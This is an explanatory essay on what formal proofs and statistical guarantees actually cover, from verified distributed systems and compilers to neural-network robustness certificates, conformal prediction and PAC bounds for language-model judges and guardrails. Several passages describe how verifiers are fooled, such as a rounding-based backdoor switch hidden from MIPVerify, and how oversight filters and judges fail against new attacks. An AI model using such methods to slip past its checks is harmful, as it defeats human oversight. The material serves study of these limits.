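*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to behave consistently even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

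| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted incorrect programs when the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
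| Distributed protocols | 0 | None |

(The paper mentions four tool bugs at one point but lists three.) The build tool decided whether a program had passed by reading the verifier's output, which gave the number of errors the prover had found on one line and reported any crash on a later line. The tool stopped reading after the first line, so it counted a crash, which produced no errors, as a pass. IronFleet's distribution also paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. Together, these faults let even a program that asserted a plain falsehood pass.

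One of the 11 shim-layer bugs was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that the program ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover how much memory the function used.

The proofs did protect the distributed protocols, which are the hardest part to get right. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems during a study of more than eight months and found none. They counted 12 in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, and the search methods differed. They attribute the result to redundancy, since a verified component can violate a verified property only if the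 programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or verifier, hides it. An error in the unverified shim layer can cause a failure without a second mistake.

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

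One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that covers most of its stages. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently produce wrong code. One made CompCert treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on certain numbers. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in line, would reject oversized numbers, and it did. Yang and colleagues also found "a handful" of crashes. Fonseca and colleagues put CompCert's total at 11 bugs, a figure that the 2011 paper by Yang and colleagues doesn't break down.

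"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no bugs in the middle stages of CompCert, where compilers optimise code, compared with 49 in the same stages of GCC and 75 in those of LLVM. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which the paper's tool, Csmith, could no longer find wrong-code bugs. The test programs didn't use floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the result is little evidence of how CompCert handles those.

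According to seL4, the kernel's proofs also rule out whole classes of error, including null-pointer dereferences and memory leaks, as long as the assumptions hold. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape, which is known to be false. seL4 acknowledges that the model leaves out timing, so the proof covers storage inside the kernel but not what an observer could learn by measuring how long operations take. seL4 advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, since these are much more likely to cause problems.

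An attack called rowhammer undermines the assumption that memory works as modelled. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, explains the attack with three neighbouring memory cells. If a program rapidly changes the outer two, electrical interference can alter the middle one without any instruction writing to it. This can happen even if a proof about ideal circuits shows that the program can't change the middle cell. Arithmetic can also break an assumption, as when rounding errors make a neural-network verifier accept a false claim.

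### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker would probably have caught the errors in the OMS and OCB2 proofs if anyone had written those proofs in a form it could check. But it can't determine whether a theorem states the property people meant to prove. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a man who believed that a formula about his operating system showed it had no leaks. Lipton proved that every function satisfies the formula, so it couldn't show whether the system had leaks. The man replied that they would have to find another formula to prove.

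Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in an example program for Chapar. The program reads a post and, if the post reports a successful upload, reads the photo that should come with it. The program's final check tested the post again instead of confirming that the photo was there, so the check could never fail.

IronFleet's specification had a subtler gap. The server ignored duplicate requests, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues removed this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that, under the specification, a single request to a counter could leave it at any value. The developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they didn't understand the intended property to include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to say so. A programmer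 who relied on the proof without reading that comment could build a payment system that charges people twice.

AI systems now write many formal proofs, as in the OSS-Verify project, where each theorem covered one test harness rather than every legal use of a library. People therefore have more theorem statements to read. Suppose a bank asks an AI to prove in Lean that its payment program never lets a balance fall below zero, and the AI represents balances as natural numbers. In Lean, natural numbers start at zero, and a subtraction that would go lower returns zero, so 5 − 8 = 0. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the theorem is true of every payment program, including one that pays out 8 from an account holding 5.

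Developers can find such mistakes by deliberately breaking the program. If someone removes the bank's check for sufficient funds and the proof still succeeds, the theorem never depended on the check. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and reruns the verifier. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a version that passed verification without filtering out duplicates. A developer had to choose which functions to test, so the method works best when someone already suspects what the specification leaves out.

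## What does a robustness certificate for a neural network guarantee?

Researchers usually certify a property called *local robustness*, which means that for one given input, no change smaller than a set size alters the classifier's answer. They certify this rather than something broader, such as that a classifier recognises stop signs, because a proof of that would need a formula for which grids of pixels show a stop sign, and nobody can write one. Image classifiers often lack local robustness. An attacker can usually find a change to a correctly labelled image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network label it wrongly.

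There are two common ways to measure the size of a change. One takes the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 2/255 lets every pixel change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and white. The other, called the ℓ₂ distance, squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a change with an ℓ₂ distance of 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

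A certified label can still be wrong, so researchers also report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and has a certificate for. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, but its certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 is 66.0%. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

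The certificate doesn't cover other kinds of change, even ones a person would hardly notice. Suppose a sharp vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of a photograph 224 pixels tall. If the camera shifts enough to move the edge sideways by one pixel, 224 pixels change completely, an ℓ₂ distance of about 15. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' summary of their results is 3. Researchers can certify camera movement directly, but one set of tests in the competition uses movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

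Because each certificate applies to only one image, a certified accuracy of 66% on test photographs doesn't show which new photographs will be safe. An operator can compute a certificate for each new image, which helps even if an attacker has already altered it. If the altered image has a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker changed it by less than 0.5, the original would have received the same label.

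### Checking the network itself

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged. A *bound-based* verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel could take and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for each label's score. If the bottom of the original label's range is above the top of every other label's range, no permitted change can alter the answer. Otherwise the verifier does not certify the answer. This can happen even when the network is robust, because the computed ranges can include values that never occur. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0.

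An *exact* verifier, also called complete, runs until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. It can do this by picking a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and treating the two cases separately, which narrows the ranges in each. The verifier keeps splitting until it settles every case. Thirty undecided units can produce more than a billion cases, so exact verification can take a very long time. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. Even with 1,000 seconds for each image, a leading verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000.

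### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use *randomised smoothing*, which doesn't require looking inside the network. They took the technique from earlier work and gave a stronger proof for it. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on each one, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

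Suppose the network answers "stop sign" on at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies of an image, where p is above one half. An attacker alters the image by an ℓ₂ distance d, which moves the centre of the noise by d. The majority vote remains "stop sign" if the network still gives that answer on more than half of the noisy copies of the altered image.

The proof uses nothing about the network except p, so it has to assume the worst network that fits. Moving the centre makes noisy images ahead of it more likely and those behind it less likely. The vote for "stop sign" therefore falls most if the network gives that answer only behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Along the direction of the change, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. For a fraction p of it to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original image, where Φ⁻¹(p)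 is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. After the attack, more than half the noise is still behind the boundary as long as the centre hasn't reached it. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If p is 0.9, the radius falls to 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

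The method works for any network, however large, and in 2019 it was the only one shown to work on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes. But the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's vote, so it doesn't apply if a company certifies that classifier and then runs the plain network to save time.

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognise. With noise of σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it labelled 44% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3.0.

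### False certificates

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. They use a lower bound that has at most a 0.001 probability of being too high. To get a bound of 0.99, the network must give about 99,100 of the copies the same label. Even if all the copies get the same label, the bound is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ = 0.5.

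The permitted error of 0.001 applies to each certificate. Cohen and colleagues ran the certification procedure on all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If it certified every image, the expected number of false certificates would be up to 10. If errors occurred at the full permitted rate, the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%. The procedure draws random noise, so running it again could produce false certificates for different images.

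Researchers can reduce this error with only a slight loss of certified radius. Allowing each certificate a one-in-ten-million chance of error is enough to be 99.9% sure that all 10,000 are true. With the same 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 then falls from about 1.9 to 1.8. Someone who reads "certified" still needs to know which error rate the researchers chose, and whether it covers one image or the whole set.

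Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The faster prediction comes without a certified radius, and the classifier abstains when the vote among the copies is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can push the vote close to even, so that the classifier often gives no answer. If a car relies on the classifier as it approaches a junction, getting no answer may be as bad as getting a wrong one.

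### Fooling verifiers with rounding

Exact and bound-based verifiers don't sample, so their certificates allow no error. However, many of them assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round the result of each calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to attack MIPVerify, an exact verifier, on small networks for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

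The researchers darkened each test image until MIPVerify only just certified it. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different label, then made random changes of at most two ten-millionths to the pixel values, hoping that rounding errors would change the label. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five standard ways of computing the same network, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network mislabelled although MIPVerify had ruled this out. A fast method of computing the network, which had larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

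These images were chosen to be borderline, so 82 in 320 is not the failure rate for ordinary photographs. The bound-based verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. Jia and Rinard also made CROWN certify incorrectly, but only with a network they had built for the purpose. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported violations inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

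An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ equals 0, because 10¹⁷ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁷. In the order 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1, the answer is 1. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used this sum to build a switch into a network. The network adds the 1 last, so the switch works, but the verifier MIPVerify lost the 1 in its calculations and treated the switch as permanently off.

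Zombori and colleagues put the switch into a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. That pixel is black in every test image, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the switch. The permitted change of 0.1 per pixel is enough to trigger it on any image, so MIPVerify should have reported that an attacker could cause an error on 100% of the images. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

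Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid a conspicuous weight of 10¹⁷ by spreading its effect over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. As a defence, they change every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. About half the time, this permanently disables the switch. When the switch still worked after changes of around one part in a billion, MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other attacks to get around this defence.

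Certifying a slightly larger change than necessary isn't reliable either, because Jia and Rinard note that an attacker may be able to enlarge the effect of rounding. A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Its certificate then holds only for the ways of computing the network that its bounds allow for, and Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers list these ways. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between a full-precision model and the version that people run, and reports that this misleads every sound verifier known to its authors. The software and chip that run the network are therefore part of the certificate's trusted base.

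### How large are the networks?

The annual verification competition gives the best picture of what current tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems in 30 sets. The table gives the best tool's results on four of those sets.

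| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 39 | 22 |

The team behind α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, proposed the two sets of photographs and set a limit of 100 seconds per problem. It left out images that a simpler method could already certify, so the tools would do better on a random sample.

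The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are particularly hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe two image transformers in the contest with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas language models commonly have billions.

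Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although one unfinished tool gave 955 of these 1,135 answers. α,β-CROWN gave one. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But the organisers can recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or if they built the problem with a known answer. The tools don't yet have to produce proofs that others can check, so anyone who relies on a "proved" result has to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues call this requirement a longer-term goal.

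### What "certified" covers for language models

The sentence classifiers in the table are the closest the contest comes to language models. They are small filters for chatbots. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded a sentence in various ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 61% of the problems it doesn't, although the counterexample may be a list that no real sentence produces. Even a successful proof covers only the filter, not the language model or a rewording that falls outside the box.

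Other certificates for text hold only if an attacker changes no more than a set number of words. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts randomised smoothing by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones, then taking a vote on the label. In a simpler scheme, a classifier labels many random choices of 5 words from a 20-word message, and the most common label wins. If an attacker replaces one word, a random choice includes it 25% of the time, so the attack can lower a label's share of the vote by at most 25 percentage points. A label that starts with more than 75% keeps its majority. With two replaced words, the label needs about 95%. With three, a random choice includes at least one of them 60% of the time, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify the label. Such a certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message.

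Smoothing takes a vote over labels, but most people use language models to write text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts the model's replies into classes, and certifies the class that wins the vote. If the classifier labels a dangerous reply "harmless", the certificate can be valid even though the reply is dangerous. Standard smoothing also needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, which is impractical when the model has to write a full reply to each one, so the paper studies how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer copies.

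## Over what is the probability in a guarantee taken?

A certificate from randomised smoothing has a small chance of being false because of the random noise the program draws. Other guarantees take their probability over something else. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers medical questions, with a filter meant to block dangerous replies, and calls the filter "safe with 95% probability".

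If the probability ranges over future inputs, the filter judges 95% of replies correctly and makes about 50,000 mistakes in a million replies. If it ranges over data, the company tuned the filter on a sample of labelled replies, and 95% of the samples it could have drawn would have produced a filter that meets some standard. The company has only one filter, which either meets the standard or doesn't. The probability could also range over the algorithm's own coin flips. The filter then uses random numbers, and it judges any given reply, however strange, correctly in 95% of runs. Finally, it could range over trajectories, or whole sequences of events, so that 95% of conversations end without a dangerous reply at any point. (The 95% could also be a degree of belief.)

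The company can reduce errors that come from coin flips by running the filter three times on each reply and taking the majority verdict, which cuts the error from 5% to 0.7% if the runs are independent. Without the majority vote, a user who can resubmit a dangerous reply 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it through. Rerunning the filter doesn't help if the sample was unlucky, because a filter tuned on a bad sample makes the same mistakes every time.

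### Error and confidence

Many theorems about learning from data have a form called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the error rate on new cases is at most ε. The number δ limits the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the error rate exceeds ε.

Suppose the filter makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 labelled replies that nobody used to build it. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the filter's true error rate by adding √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of replies. With δ = 0.05, this adds 3.9 percentage points, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5.9%. If the developers tried 100 filters on the same replies and kept the best, they must divide δ by 100. If the best one made 20 mistakes, the bound rises to 8.2%.

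The error bound rises slowly as δ shrinks, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million raises the single filter's bound from 5.9% to 10.3%. The company could then truthfully advertise 99.9999% confidence, even though the filter may get one reply in ten wrong. Reducing the error bound is harder, because halving the added margin takes four times as much data.

The two numbers are especially easy to confuse when they are equal, because "a 90% guarantee" could refer to either. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets both to 0.1 for a program that lists the objects in a photograph. On average, at most 10% of the labels the program lists should be wrong, and the chance of drawing data that lead to a higher error rate is below 10%.

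### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes a classifier return a list of possible labels instead of just one, and guarantees how often the list contains the right label. It needs labelled cases that the classifier wasn't trained on, called calibration cases. In a simple version, each case gets a score of one minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

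To allow a miss rate of α with n calibration cases, the developers sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new case, the program scores every possible label and lists those at or below the threshold. The theorem is that the list contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this condition.

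The correct label is on the list exactly when its score is at or below the threshold. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, that score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of all the scores, so it is among the lowest k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

The proof doesn't require the classifier to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores produce valid lists, but those lists are random samples of the labels, long enough to contain the right one at the required rate.

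With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 901, and the probability is 901/1001, or just over 90%. This is an average over the new case and the calibration sample. A company calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on many cases, so its customers get whatever rate that one sample produced. If the scores have no ties, this rate follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Nearly half of companies that followed this procedure would end up slightly below 90%, and about 2% below 88%. With only 100 calibration cases, the standard deviation is about 0.03.

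*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes the mean of this curve, which is all the usual guarantee controls, from its lower tail, which determines how often a calibration sample gives a low rate. A company can control the tail by choosing a stricter threshold. If it uses the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, at least 95% of calibration samples give a rate of 90% or more. This is a PAC guarantee with an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, though the stricter threshold makes the lists somewhat longer.

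### Averages and individuals

The theorem provides *marginal coverage*, which means that the lists contain the right answer at the stated rate on average over all cases. Suppose they contain it in 95% of cases for nine tenths of users and in 45% of cases for the remaining tenth. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. Users in the smaller group may rely on that figure, but their lists omit the right answer in 55% of cases.

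In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a predicted range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Patients would rather have *conditional coverage*, which means a 95% chance that the range is correct for someone with their age, history and symptoms.

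No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. Barber and colleagues restate a result that Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. If a method achieves conditional coverage for every possible population, then its predicted ranges have infinite average length for almost every patient whose exact measurements have no chance of recurring. The calibration data contain nobody with this patient's exact measurements. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the data don't rule out any response, so the range has to include every possible response.

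Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then miss only 0.5% of patients, so even if all of those patients belong to one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. But this makes the ranges very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method that achieves this coverage without assumptions about the population can produce much narrower ranges on average.

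Developers can do better by naming the groups in advance and calibrating separately for each, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for a medical classifier that must work for all ethnic groups. This protects only the named groups, and it leaves less calibration data for each. A group with a tenth of 1,000 calibration cases has 100, so the standard deviation is again 0.03. Developers can also add assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

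PAC guarantees can hide the same differences. Some systems save money by sending easy questions to a language model that answers directly and hard ones to a model that reasons at length first. "PAC reasoning" limits the average performance loss from this routing, with a stated confidence. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the loss can still be much larger for some groups of questions, and says that it is impossible to give a full guarantee for each question.

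### Random noise and random runs

*Differential privacy* limits what published results can reveal about any one person, and the probability in its guarantee is taken only over randomness added to protect privacy. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken an illegal drug. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken the drug answers "yes" with probability 75%, and someone who hasn't answers "yes" with probability 25%. Whether a person has taken the drug therefore changes the probability of either answer by at most a factor of three.

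Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. The probability of any possible result from one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. Here ε measures loss of privacy rather than error. In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. The definition contains no assumption about the population, so the limit holds even if an adversary picked all the other participants and knows their secrets.

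The protection disappears if an adversary can predict the coin flips. Repetition also weakens it. If researchers ask the same question ten times and everyone uses fresh coins each time, the factor of 3 becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A statement that data are "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε and the number of releases it covers.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A common form of safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the expected number of violations, such as collisions, in each run. This expected number is an average over possible runs, called trajectories, which vary because both the surroundings and the program's choices are partly random.

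Suppose a robot arm is allowed an average of 0.01 dangerous contacts per shift. One program makes one dangerous contact in every 100 shifts. Another makes 50 in a single shift out of every 5,000. Both meet the limit exactly, although a worker might survive the first program's bad shift and not the second's. Because contacts come in whole numbers, the limit implies that at most 1% of shifts contain any. But if the limit is an average of 25 violations per run, a program that commits 25 in every run also satisfies it. Engineers who want to guard against runs with many violations can instead limit the chance of any violation, or the average number in the worst 5% of runs.

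### When the inputs change

| Guarantee | What is random | What is fixed | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC bound | The sample of data; the error rate also averages over new cases | The population that supplies both | New cases from a different population; choices made on the same data without accounting for them |
| Conformal prediction | The calibration cases and the new case | The classifier, its settings and the target rate | Any change after calibration that makes new scores behave differently |
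| Randomised smoothing | Noise that the program draws | The network and the image | A change larger than the certified radius; use of the network without the noise |
| Differential privacy | Noise that the publisher adds | The data, which can be the worst possible | Predictable noise; more releases than the analysis counted |
| Limit on expected violations | The course of each run | The program and the odds in its surroundings | Surroundings with different odds, or an opponent who controls them |

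A shift in the population can break a marginal guarantee even if the system handles every type of case as before. If the lists are right for 95% of one group and 45% of another, the average falls from 90% to 70% when the second group grows from a tenth of users to half. The limit on expected violations can fail in the same way when a robot starts working with someone who reaches across it more often than the people it trained with.

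A filter can correctly judge 95% of ordinary replies and still fail every time against an attacker who keeps sending one request that gets past it. Smoothing and differential privacy were designed with an adversary in mind, but the adversary controls only the change to the image in smoothing and only the contents of the data in differential privacy.

A shift can occur even when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained language models the same and changed only how they ran the models. They varied *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choices.

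The test covered eight small language models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction with a 90% target gave lists that contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched the calibration settings. When Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated under other settings, the rate fell to an average of 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst choice of settings. The rate fell less on common-sense questions, from 91.2% to an average of 82.7%. On commands for mobile phones, the average stayed within a few percentage points of the target.

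A change in temperature alone can cause this. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the threshold for inclusion on the list is at least 20%. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. If the third answer is the correct one, the list no longer contains it, even though the model ranks the answers in the same order.

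Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that the operator might use and keeping the most permissive threshold. The 90% guarantee then holds under each of those settings, but the lists are longer. The company that calibrates the system also has to know how others will run it.

### Guarantees for language models

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to the factual accuracy of language model answers. The abstract reports that the method "can provide 80-90% correctness guarantees" while keeping most of the original text. The method splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold set on calibration questions. With a 90% target, the theorem guarantees that *all* the remaining claims are true with probability at least 90%. This probability is an average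 over calibration samples and new questions.

This is stricter than it may sound, since a single false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. But an answer with no claims left counts as a success. Suppose the method deletes everything from 80 of 100 answers, and half of the other 20 still contain a false claim. The method meets its target because only 10 of the 100 answers contain a false claim, but anyone who receives a non-empty answer has an even chance of getting one with a false claim.

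In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim and how many of those were entirely true. They gave the language models reference texts that contained the information needed to answer. At high factuality targets, the method often left too little of the answer to be useful.

Chen and colleagues also calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. With this mismatch, the share of entirely true answers could fall below the target, most noticeably on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target but deleted many more true claims, and these methods behaved differently with other models.

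In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible falsehoods. The share of entirely true answers dropped sharply as the number of falsehoods rose. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration data as well restored the target, but left many more answers empty. These results don't contradict the theorem, because each test broke the theorem's assumption that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. The assumption also fails when users start asking about new subjects, and the operator may not notice.

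Even with matching data, the guarantee holds only on average. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably under-represented. The guarantee may therefore be least useful to readers who look up obscure people, even though they may need it most.

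Other guarantees for language models cover different events. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) has a model generate responses until the set probably contains at least one acceptable one. A set with one good medical answer and four harmful ones would count as a success, which is fine if a doctor picks from the set but not if the patient does.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives a PAC guarantee for *judges*, language models that decide whether another model's reply is safe. Its bound lets developers train and certify a judge on the same labelled replies, which an ordinary test doesn't allow. The bound includes a penalty for complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to describe how training changed an existing judge.

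This resembles the earlier correction for trying 100 filters. Training effectively chooses among all possible adjustments, so the permitted 5% chance of a false bound has to be divided among all of them, with larger shares for those that have shorter descriptions. In a simplified version of the bound, the penalty added to the training error is √((L ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n), where L is the length of the description in bits and n is the number of labelled replies. For a 90-bit description, the penalty is about 20 percentage points with 792 labelled replies and about 1 point with 300,567.

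Those are the sizes of the smallest and largest datasets that Lamb and colleagues used. On the largest, LoRA, a popular way of adjusting models, needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and the bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing. Their most compact method lowered the bound to between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the judge, but its error rate on test data was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

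In their abstract, Lamb and colleagues call the results "a practical route toward certifiable scalable oversight", where scalable oversight means using AI to supervise AI. Their 95% confidence level is taken over the draw of labelled replies. The guarantee covers the judge's average error on replies from one generator, with the same settings, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and mix of user requests as in the labelled data. That data can include attacks, but if attackers later try something new or the operator edits the system prompt, the bound no longer applies and someone must recompute it with suitable data.

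An average error rate also combines false alarms with missed dangers. If 15% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, a judge that approves every reply has an error rate of 15%, so it would satisfy a bound of 16.9% without ever catching an unsafe reply.

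## What is a guarantee worth if it rests on a prior or on unlimited computation?

Bayesian methods, unlike PAC and conformal guarantees, require someone to judge in advance which explanations of the world are likely. They start with a *prior*, a set of candidate theories weighted by how plausible each seems, and adjust the weights as data arrive to get the *posterior*. A bound on harm computed from the posterior therefore depends partly on what someone believed before seeing the data.

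*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such a bound as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, a separate program calculates the chance of harm under each theory and blocks the action if a cautious estimate based on these chances is too high. In GS AI terms, the theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the guardrail is the verifier.

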